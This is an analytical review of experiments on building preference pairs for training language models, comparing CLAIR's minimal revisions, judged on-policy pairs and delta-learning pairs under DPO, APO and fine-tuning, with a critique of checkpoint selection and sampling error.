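D'Oosterlinck and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, so their experiment measures what further training adds. The four datasets use the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The first contains the CLAIR pairs. The second contains on-policy pairs judged by GPT-4-turbo, which is the standard method, and the third contains off-policy pairs with judgments from UltraFeedback. The fourth pairs Llama's answer with a preferred answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote without revising Llama's. The judged on-policy dataset has 32,000 pairs and the others have about 29,000 each.

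The researchers trained on each dataset with DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, paired KTO, and supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers, for a total of 20 runs. Each run made 18 passes through its dataset in batches of 16 pairs, and they saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every pass.

The main test was MixEval-Hard, which contains difficult questions with known answers from sixteen older benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a model's answer matches the known one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose it because it is cheap to run and its ranking of models has a 0.96 correlation with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. They used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. Before the extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

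The table gives the gain of the best checkpoint in each run on the June version, in percentage points.

| Pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | Fine-tuning | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 | 2.15 | 0.95 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| Judged on-policy | 4.00 | 2.45 | 0.65 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| Judged off-policy | 1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| Unrevised stronger answer | −5.00 | −1.20 | 2.45 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

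CLAIR with APO-zero did best by three points and raised the score to 49.10%. GPT-4-turbo scored about 17 points higher than the original Llama model, so the gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of that gap. (The −1.95 for fine-tuning on off-policy pairs can't be right as printed, because the paper gives the average of the same 18 checkpoints as −1.63, and the best can't be below the average.)

The choice of objective affected results far more with CLAIR pairs than with the standard judged on-policy pairs. On CLAIR pairs, APO-zero and APO-down ended 8.7 points apart. On judged pairs, all four preference objectives produced gains of between 2.45 and 4.65 points. With DPO, the gain was 4.00 points on judged pairs but only 0.55 on CLAIR pairs.

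On CLAIR pairs, APO-zero gained 7.65 points and paired KTO gained 2.15. This difference is also surprisingly large, since the two losses differ only in the value of the anchor. Either the anchor matters a great deal for these pairs, or a single run is a noisy measure.

### The second set of questions

On the August version, thirteen of the twenty combinations gained at least four points, and CLAIR's lead nearly disappeared.

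| Pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | Fine-tuning | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 5.05 | 4.65 | 2.70 | 5.95 | −1.20 |
| Judged on-policy | 5.20 | 5.05 | 4.20 | 5.35 | 4.25 |
| Judged off-policy | 4.30 | 4.05 | 2.85 | 4.65 | 4.80 |
| Unrevised stronger answer | −3.10 | 2.25 | 5.05 | −4.85 | 1.65 |

CLAIR with APO-zero was still the best combination, but it beat judged on-policy pairs with the same objective by only 0.6 points. Its lead over the unpaired form of APO-zero, which gained 5.60 points on the judged pairs, was 0.35 points.

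DPO also no longer did poorly on CLAIR pairs, gaining 5.05 points, almost as much as on judged on-policy pairs. The June result is therefore weak evidence for the theory that DPO fails on nearly identical answers, since the failure appeared on one set of questions and not on another. Some failures did recur on both versions. APO-down made the model worse on CLAIR pairs, and DPO and APO-zero made it worse on pairs with an unrevised stronger answer.

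Contextual AI, where D'Oosterlinck did this work as an intern, advertises a "~2x performance increase" over conventional methods. That fits the June version, where CLAIR with APO-zero gained 1.9 times as much as DPO on judged on-policy pairs (7.65 against 4.00), but in the August version the ratio is 1.1.

### Sampling error and the choice of checkpoint

The June version has 988 questions, so a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The 3-point difference between the best CLAIR model and the best model trained on judged pairs could therefore be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 7.65-point gain over the starting model. A test would need tens of thousands of questions to distinguish two models that are 0.6 points apart, as on the August version.

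Each gain in the two tables also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the test itself. This favours runs whose scores fluctuate. With APO-zero on CLAIR pairs, the 18 checkpoints gained 2.93 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.98. If the scores varied only by chance, the best of 18 would on average lie about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, at 6.5 points. Some of the variation surely comes from real changes during training, but picking the best checkpoint could account for much of the difference between the average gain of 2.93 and the highest of 7.65.

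D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also report the averages, which avoid this problem. For each dataset, the table gives the highest average for any paired objective or fine-tuning method. The same one had the highest average on both versions.

| Pairs | Objective | June average | August average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | APO-zero | 2.93 | 4.39 |
| Judged on-policy | APO-down | 1.60 | 3.06 |
| Judged off-policy | APO-down | 0.64 | 3.52 |
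| Unrevised stronger answer | Fine-tuning | 0.49 | 2.73 |

CLAIR leads here too, by 1.3 points in June and 0.9 in August. Unpaired APO-zero again narrows the August lead, because it averaged 3.92 on judged on-policy pairs. These averages include early and late checkpoints that no developer would release, so they probably understate what each method can achieve.

The rule for choosing between the APO variants favors APO-zero for judged on-policy pairs. The best checkpoints support that choice, but on average APO-down did better on these pairs on both versions, and APO-zero gained only 0.02 points on the June version.

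The paper lists the best result for each version separately. Choosing the checkpoint on one version and reporting its score on the other would have been cleaner. The paper also describes one run per combination, so the standard deviations show how much a model changed during training, not how much a second run would have differed.

### Which questions the model got right

The overall score hides large differences between the benchmarks that supply the questions. The table compares the best June checkpoints by source, in percent correct. The last row combines the thirteen smaller sources, weighted by number of questions.

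| Source | Questions | Before | CLAIR | Judged on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 267 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 231 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 167 | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| Thirteen others | 323 | 41.2 | 50.7 | 42.3 |

TriviaQA accounts for about half of CLAIR's gain. The 29,000 edited answers are unlikely to have taught the model so many new facts, and accuracy on TriviaQA questions rose with all four datasets. Part of the improvement may come from a change in how the model presents what it already knows, such as committing to an answer instead of hedging.

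On MMLU, the CLAIR model lost 4.7 points. A change of that size on 231 questions could be due to chance, but the score also fell with the other datasets, to 42.0, 36.8 and 34.6. Further preference training seems to have slightly reduced the model's accuracy on academic questions whichever method produced the pairs, and CLAIR pairs reduced it more than judged on-policy pairs did.

On the three largest sources combined, the CLAIR model and the model trained on judged pairs scored nearly the same, 48.0% and 47.8%. CLAIR's lead on the June version therefore comes from the remaining third of the questions, where no benchmark contributes more than 71 questions. One of these is CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, where CLAIR scored 72% and the judged pairs 60%. On the 38 mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, the model that had copied GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers did best. Every model failed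 the only two programming questions.

### Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2

MixEval-Hard measures whether answers are correct. CLAIR's revisions are also meant to make answers clearer and more engaging, which AlpacaEval 2 comes closer to measuring. Because AlpacaEval 2 is expensive, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran it only on each run's two best checkpoints on MixEval-Hard and averaged the results.

Judged on-policy pairs gave the best result in this comparison, raising the length-adjusted win rate by 7.63 points when used with APO-down. Fine-tuning on GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers raised it by 6.99 points, and CLAIR raised it by at most 5.08, with APO-zero. DPO on judged on-policy pairs, the most conventional choice, gained 4.98 points, nearly the same as CLAIR with APO-zero. DPO did better than either APO variant on the off-policy pairs, but it was never the best objective on the June questions.

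The researchers trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers and it was practical to test every checkpoint on it. They also doubt that AlpacaEval's length adjustment always works. The adjustment estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its competitor's. If nearly all of the model's answers are longer, there are too few short ones to base the estimate on. The researchers suspect this happened with the model that gained 6.99 points, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average.

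This objection doesn't explain why the judged pairs did better than CLAIR, because the winning model's answers grew by 386 characters, less than the 520 for CLAIR with APO-zero. The 2.55-point difference between the two models may still be partly due to chance, since the test has only 805 prompts.

A few runs also went badly wrong and produced much longer answers. Fine-tuning on the off-policy winners added 12,669 characters to the average answer, or roughly 2,000 words, which suggests that the model often failed to stop. Its win rate fell by 22 points. Fine-tuning on CLAIR's revisions added 6,108 characters.

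These results all come from one target model with 8 billion parameters and one reviser, which was also the judge. They don't show whether CLAIR would keep its lead with a larger model, or with a reviser closer in strength to the model it corrects.

### Revised pairs with plain DPO

Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of the data more simply, by comparing ordinary DPO on existing preference pairs with ordinary DPO on BMC's guided revisions of those pairs. For question answering and mathematics, if a pair needed no revision, they excluded it from both datasets. They also tuned the training settings separately for each method.

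The target model was Llama-2-7B for question answering and mathematics. For chat, the target models were the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both first fine-tuned on conversations. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts with an automatic judge, and its win rates here are not adjusted for answer length. All figures are in percent.

| Test | Before DPO | Original pairs | Revised pairs |
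|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, average of four tests | 59.0 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 47.6 | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, Llama | 7.5 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted, Llama | 4.7 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama | 2.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, Mistral | 8.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted, Mistral | 5.9 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
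| Arena-Hard, Mistral | 2.2 | 13.6 | 15.9 |

In question answering, revision nearly doubled DPO's gain over the fine-tuned model, and scores rose on all four tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The improvement in mathematics is small enough to be chance, and the score on one of the four mathematics tests didn't change.

The large gain for Llama on AlpacaEval 2 comes entirely from the length adjustment. Without it, the model trained on revised pairs won slightly less often than the one trained on original pairs. It also won slightly less often on Arena-Hard, where the 0.8-point difference is well within sampling error. Its answers were about a quarter shorter in both tests, so it won about as often with fewer words, which many users would count as an improvement. Jiang and colleagues say that revision cuts answers to about 75% of their usual length, but with Mistral the reduction was only 7% to 10%.

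DPO on CLAIR pairs had the opposite effect and made answers much longer. The reviser's instructions probably explain some of the difference. CLAIR prompts the reviser for a more engaging answer, which encourages additions, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked only for the changes needed to improve the losing answer.

In their experiments, DPO also clearly learned from light edits after a single pass through the data. In chat, that pass took about 480 updates with 128 pairs each, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' runs on CLAIR pairs lasted more than 32,000 updates with 16 pairs each. In those longer runs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and only later began to lower the probability of both answers. Shorter training may therefore avoid some of the harm, although the two experiments also differ in their starting models and in who wrote the losing answers.

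### Changing the objective instead

A developer who is unhappy with DPO on ordinary pairs can keep the pairs and change the loss, which requires no revisions. Jiang and colleagues included several such alternatives, and SimPO was the strongest of them in chat. SimPO has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length.

On the original, unedited pairs, SimPO gave Llama a length-adjusted win rate of 21.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.6% on Arena-Hard. DPO on revised pairs reached 20.6% and 16.8% on the same benchmarks. With Mistral, the revised pairs did better on AlpacaEval 2 (18.6% against 16.8%) and SimPO did better on Arena-Hard (18.4% against 15.9%). Revision had its clearest advantage on questions with definite answers. In question answering, DPO on revised pairs scored 63.4%, while SimPO scored 59.1%, hardly more than the model before preference training.

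The two approaches can also be combined. Jiang and colleagues applied their full method, which gives extra weight to the edited words, to five objectives. It improved question answering with all five, by 2.5 to 3.9 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain was 6.4 points with DPO but 0.6 with SimPO. The edits may have added less to SimPO because it was already better at chat.

The full method kept its advantage with a larger model. With Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it scored 45.1% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.3% for DPO, and 40.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.6%. These scores reflect both the revised pairs and the weights, and Jiang and colleagues don't report the effect of the revised pairs alone for this model.

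### Results by edit distance

Jiang and colleagues tested whether fewer differences always make a pair more useful, in which case DPO should do best on the pairs whose answers are most alike. They trained Llama-3-8B separately on each of their six groups of UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by edit distance. The average distance, as a fraction, rose from 0.57 in the first group to 0.95 in the last.

Plain DPO did best on pairs of intermediate similarity. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores were 7.68, 9.49, 10.50, 10.01, 8.57 and 7.91, ordered from the most similar pairs to the least similar. A score near 10 has a sampling error of about one point, so the order of neighbouring groups is uncertain, but the groups at both ends scored lower than those in the middle.

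The researchers then revised the pairs in each group and trained again with plain DPO. They report that revision helped in every group. The table gives the results for the four groups with the smallest original distances.

| Group | Distance, original | Score, original | Distance, revised | Score, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 7.68 | 0.45 | 10.82 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 9.49 | 0.52 | 10.87 |
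| 3 | 0.73 | 10.50 | 0.56 | 12.54 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 10.01 | 0.61 | 14.34 |

Edit distance alone is a poor guide to the value of a pair. The original pairs in group 1 and the revised pairs in group 3 have almost the same distance, 0.57 and 0.56, but their scores are 7.68 and 12.54. Two separately written answers may be similar because they are equally good or make the same mistake, in which case the model learns little from the small difference between them, whereas a reviser makes a small difference on purpose.

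Among these revised pairs, scores rose with the distance between the original answer and its revision, from 10.82 for the most lightly edited group to 14.34 for the most heavily edited. The lightly edited group may have done worst because its answers needed less repair. The groups contain different prompts and original answers, so the trend doesn't establish that heavier editing is better, but it is evidence against simply choosing the pairs with the fewest edits.

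Even in the first group, the revised pairs have an average distance of 0.45, so these revisions, like CLAIR's, change much more than a word or two.

### Independent comparisons

The groups that developed CLAIR and BMC ran the experiments described so far, and independent comparisons of revised pairs with judged pairs appear to be rare. Later research on preference data mostly compares existing datasets or studies related questions.

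*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five widely used open datasets by training a Llama and a Qwen model on each with DPO. It classes two as general, two as aimed at helpfulness (one of which is UltraFeedback) and one as programming. CLAIR's dataset isn't among them, so the study doesn't test preference pairs made by revision against pairs made by judging.

Huang and Goyal's *DCRM* measures the quality of a preference pair by combining the distance between the two answers with the difference in their rewards, and applies this measure to three common types of preference data. A pair rates highly if it has few irrelevant differences and large desired ones. This is much the same ideal as CLAIR's, but DCRM treats closeness and improvement as separate quantities.

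*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) compares three ways of making winning answers for the same losing answers. Its own method, which uses hints to guide the model's reflection, produced the pairs with the largest KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and the paper treats this as a sign of a stronger preference signal. That is almost the opposite of the standard D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use. The result doesn't directly contradict theirs, because KL divergence doesn't count changed words, but it shows that researchers still disagree about whether the answers in a good pair should be close together or far apart.

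A direct replication would take fairly little compute, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues have released their code and datasets. They list training times of 12.5 to 20 hours for the unpaired objectives on a single machine with eight H100 processors. Repeating the two leading combinations, APO-zero on CLAIR pairs and on judged on-policy pairs, with several random seeds would show whether they differ by more than the variation between runs.

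## Whether the small difference or the better answer does the work

A CLAIR pair has two advantages over an ordinary one. Its answers share more text, and a much stronger model has improved the winner. Either advantage, or the size of the quality gap between the answers, could explain the good results. If the answers' closeness matters, developers should collect light edits. If the winner's quality matters, they should collect the best answers they can find, whatever the wording. If only the gap matters, two mediocre answers will do, provided one is clearly worse than the other.

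### The control with unrevised answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built the control dataset with GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers to separate the effect of closeness from that of quality. Training on these pairs made the model worse on the June questions with all four pairwise objectives. They conclude that the contrast created by revision is a major reason for CLAIR's performance. Likelihoods and rewards on held-out pairs moved in similar ways for both datasets, but the test scores were very different. They attribute this to the content of the pairs, because most differences in a CLAIR pair are improvements, while many in a control pair are irrelevant.

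The winners' quality alone doesn't explain the result. On the August questions, the revisions were worse examples to copy than the unrevised answers but, with APO-zero, much better winners in a pair. (The June results are less useful here, because fine-tuning on the revisions has exactly the same average and standard deviation as fine-tuning on the judged on-policy winners, possibly through a copying error.)

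The setup may have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, though. The researchers cut every answer off after 512 tokens, so a model trained to copy long answers may not have learned where to stop. They also used the same learning rate for all objectives.

The control changes more than how close the two answers are. As a reviser, GPT-4-turbo had a draft to check and wrote down its reasoning first, so its revisions may contain fewer errors than the answers it wrote from scratch, or different ones. Revisions also keep some of Llama's wording, which probably makes them more likely under Llama than new answers by GPT-4-turbo. In the control, GPT-4-turbo's style appears in every sentence of the winning answers and in none of the losing answers. The experiment is good evidence that the relation between the two answers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of edits.

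### The case for the winning answer

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the winners. They scored several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model, then used the scores to choose pairs that varied in the winner's quality and in the gap in quality between winner and loser. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, on these pairs. The table gives the change in four test scores, averaged over three training runs.

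| Change in the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better winners, gap about 3.5 | +8.7 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Better winners, gap about 1.4 | +7.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| Gap from 1.9 to 3.5, same winners | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Gap from 1.3 to 4.5, same winners | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Better winners raised AlpacaEval 2 scores more than a wider gap did, even for changes of the same size. Each point of winner quality on the reward model's scale added 2.3 to 4.0 points, and each point of gap added 0.3 to 0.9. The effect was smaller on the other tests, which don't rely on a judge's overall preference. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from features that the reward model and the judge both score highly, such as a particular format.

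None of these pairs came from revision, and the experiment doesn't vary the size of an edit. It offers a plausible reason why CLAIR slightly outperformed judged on-policy pairs, since a GPT-4-turbo revision probably beats the better of two Llama answers. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers did so badly.

### What DPO converges to

Pan and colleagues also derive the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let π_w(y | x) be the share of answer y among the winners for a prompt and π_l(y | x) its share among the losers. If winners and losers are independent draws, the optimum is

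π(y | x) ∝ [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y | x)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities need rescaling to add up to 1. If β = 1 and the losers come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the optimum is the winners' distribution. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the winners limit what DPO can achieve, and call it unreasonable to expect answers much better than the winners.

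At smaller values of β, however, the same formula allows exactly that. The table applies it to a prompt with three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference model | Winners | Losers | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 20% | 50% | 6% | about 0% |
| Fair | 50% | 60% | 40% | 52% | 9% |
| Good | 30% | 20% | 10% | 42% | 91% |

Only 20% of the winners here are good, compared with 30% of the reference model's answers. But good answers are twice as common among winners as among losers, and with β = 0.1 the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, which gives 1,024. Real training stops long before this optimum and uses only a few answers per prompt. Still, this ratio matters at least as much in the formula as the winners' quality.

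The derivation also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. Another theorem by Pan and colleagues implies that an answer missing from the data keeps its probability, whereas in likelihood displacement such answers can become much more probable.

Revised pairs violate the assumption of independent draws, because each winner comes from its own loser. Suppose 90% of winners and 10% of losers are right. With independent draws, a right winner is paired with a wrong loser 81% of the time and a wrong winner with a right loser 1% of the time, so the best reward gap between right and wrong answers is log 81 ≈ 4.4. If a reviser instead corrects a wrong answer in 90% of pairs and makes a right answer wrong in the other 10%, the best gap is only log 9 ≈ 2.2, even though the shares of right answers among winners and losers are the same. Lightly edited pairs also never contain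 two different approaches to a problem, so the loss doesn't determine which approach to prefer, while the formula would.

### When DPO reduces to fine-tuning

In another theorem, Pan and colleagues keep the winners fixed and draw new losers from the target model throughout training. When β is small, both answers in a pair receive nearly equal pushes, one up and one down. But the downward pushes fall on the model's own samples, and these cancel out on average: since probabilities add up to 1, the average of ∇log π over a model's own answers is zero. What remains is approximately

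∇loss ≈ (β/2) × ∇[−average of log π(y_w | x) + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The first term in the brackets is the loss for fine-tuning on the winners, and the second penalizes moving away from the reference model. In the experiment, fine-tuning and online DPO gave similar results. With UltraFeedback winners, fine-tuning scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 37.6, and they were within a point of each other on the other four tests. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of ten comparisons across two datasets.

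CLAIR's losers also come from the target model, so on average its first DPO update matches a fine-tuning update on the revisions. This holds even though the winners depend on the losers, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. But CLAIR's losers stay fixed while the model changes, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reused them 18 times. Their August results suggest that the losers mattered, since APO-zero gained about twice as much from the pairs as fine-tuning did from the winners alone.

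### Weak winners and weaker losers

Developers can also get useful pairs from two weak models, without editing any answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than its own. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Target model | Winners | Before | Fine-tuning on winners | DPO on pairs |
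|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Answers by weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answers by weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own answers | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

In the last row, the losers come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On-policy winners can't teach the model anything by example, so the small gain must come from the comparison. When the researchers swapped winners and losers, the score fell to 63.2. Pan and colleagues instead put the target model's own answers into 10% of the pairs. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the winners were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

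*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trains Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. For every prompt, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the winner and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct the loser. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original Tülu 3 pairs, which rely on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on the Qwen pairs scored 36.1 and the larger Qwen model only 17.8, so at least on this test, the quality of the winners did not set an upper limit for the trained model.

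Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models. Results improved with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better winning answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as the target model's own. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, saw steady gains from better winning answers, perhaps partly because their largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks, most of which test knowledge or reasoning.

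Making the preferred answer better than the rejected one wasn't always enough to improve the model. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion one, and both answers in a pair became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected answers from which the model could have learned.

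A simpler test measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the winner and two in the loser, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers instead lowered the number from 5.9 to 4.4. With DPO, a consistent difference of one heading moved the model far beyond both answers. This effect is useful when the difference is a correction, but harmful when it is only a reviser's habit.

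### Why a gap between weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each feature. The strength of a model is the cosine α between its weights and the ideal ones, so α = 1 is perfect. Two teachers with strengths α_c and α_r label the examples, and a student with strength α₀ learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. The main condition for the student to improve is

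(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap is positive if the better teacher is further than the worse one in the direction of the student's errors. For a student with α₀ = 0.8 and teachers with 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so training helps if the overlap is below 0.09. The overlap is close to zero if there are many features and the errors are unrelated, but language models trained on similar text may share errors.

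On this account, light edits could reduce the overlap, because a reviser that copies most of an answer adds few errors of its own. Geng and colleagues mention light human edits of weak answers as a possible source of pairs. Minimal contrast would then make the useful difference easier to learn, though it wouldn't be necessary for learning.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes large-scale use of the method. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse, but the same texts became useful as winners when the developers paired them with much poorer answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) examines which differences matter in such reasoning pairs. The correctness of the final answers did not explain the gains. Training on the 1,000 pairs that differed most in reasoning quality was enough to bring improvements, and coherence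 between steps was an especially good criterion for selecting pairs.

### Style as a clue to the label

If one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, the target model can learn to tell the authors apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share p_w of winners and p_l of losers, guessing from it alone is right with probability

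½ + ½ × |p_w − p_l|

For example, if 80% of winners and 30% of losers contain a list, guessing by lists is right 75% of the time.

Curci and colleagues' experiments contradict Geng and colleagues' more optimistic results. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on pairs from many models with an AI judge raised its average on four tests by 4.80 points, while training on pairs from two fixed models without a judge lowered it by 0.14 on average. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting features separated winners from losers well for one combination of two models and perfectly for another. When nine models wrote the answers, still without a judge, three of four target models improved more than with two fixed models. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style features directly, so the evidence that these features caused the poor results is indirect.

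They didn't test revised pairs, but their formula also applies to them. They derive it for independent answers, but the share of pairs in which only the winner has a feature, minus the share in which only the loser has it, is always p_w − p_l. If a reviser raises the share of answers with lists from 30% to 35%, guessing the winner by lists is right only 52.5% of the time. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' control, GPT-4-turbo always writes the winner and Llama the loser, so style may predict the label almost perfectly. In judged on-policy pairs, one model writes both answers, and these pairs did nearly as well as CLAIR on the August questions. This fits the idea that CLAIR's edits help mainly by keeping the style the same.

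Style can't be the whole explanation, since Geng and colleagues got good results when one model wrote all the winners and another wrote all the losers. One difference is that the losers in the control are the target model's own answers, so the model has to abandon its own style to avoid theirs.

### Large and fine differences

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, try to settle the dispute over large and fine differences by starting from the model that training should produce. They divide each answer's probability under this desired model, π*, by its probability under the reference model. After rescaling, the result describes what the model still has to learn, which they call differential information. If the winners come from the reference model, the ideal losers have the distribution

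π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_ref(y) / π*(y)]^β

Suppose the reference model's answers are 20% poor, 50% fair and 30% good, and the desired shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. With β = 1, the losers should be 33% poor, 52% fair and 15% good. With β = 0.1, they should be 21%, 51% and 28%, almost the same as the winners' 20%, 50% and 30%. The ideal difference between winners and losers therefore depends on β and on how much the model has to change.

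The formula supports small differences only between the distributions that the answers are drawn from. Two answers from nearly identical distributions can still share no sentences, so the formula gives no reason to prefer edited pairs. In CLAIR, the losing answers, rather than the winning ones, also come from the reference model.

Won and colleagues also distinguish tasks by entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over possible answers. They argue that following general instructions involves many qualities at once and requires high-entropy information. Learning it makes the model spread its probability over more answers, so winning answers become less likely as a normal part of learning. Factual questions require low-entropy information, which concentrates probability on fewer answers.

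They tested this with a variant of DPO that raises the winner's probability without raising the loser's. Mistral-7B did better with the variant than with ordinary DPO on eight question-answering tests, but worse on WildBench, a test of general instructions. On Arena-Hard, the variant did worse than all four DPO runs with one dataset and better than one of them with the other. The argument about entropy is qualitative, and the researchers say one of their entropy estimates may be an outlier. If the argument is right, an edit that corrects a fact and an edit that makes an answer more engaging may call for different objectives, even if both change equally few words.

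### An experiment that would decide

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of original and revised pairs comes close to a direct test. In question answering, both sets of pairs had the same rejected answers, and the preferred answers in both sets followed the correct answer. DPO did better with the revised preferred answers, which were closer to the rejected ones. However, the original and revised preferred answers had different authors, and the revised ones also contained more of the target model's own wording.

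A cleaner experiment would keep the winner the same and change only the loser. The target model answers each prompt several times, and a reviser lightly corrects one answer, A, to produce the winner. One dataset pairs this winner with A, and the other pairs it with B, another of the target model's answers that has the same mistake, the same quality score and about the same length, but different wording. The datasets then match in winner quality, authorship, length and quality gap, and differ only in how closely the loser's wording matches the winner's. Mathematics problems would suit this experiment because software can find solutions that reach the same wrong result.

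Two further comparisons would test the rival explanations: making the losing answer worse while leaving the winning one unchanged, and improving both answers by the same amount.

| Explanation | Closer loser, same quality | Worse loser, same winner | Both answers better, same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal contrast | Helps | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Winner quality | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
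| Delta learning | Helps only by reducing noise | Helps up to a limit | Little effect once winners match the model |

The edits would have to be lighter than CLAIR's, or the winner might be barely closer to A than to B. The researchers should also train with both DPO and APO-zero, because under DPO likelihood displacement could hide the benefit of close pairs. If scores are near 50%, the difference between two models on a 5,000-question test has a sampling error of about one percentage point.
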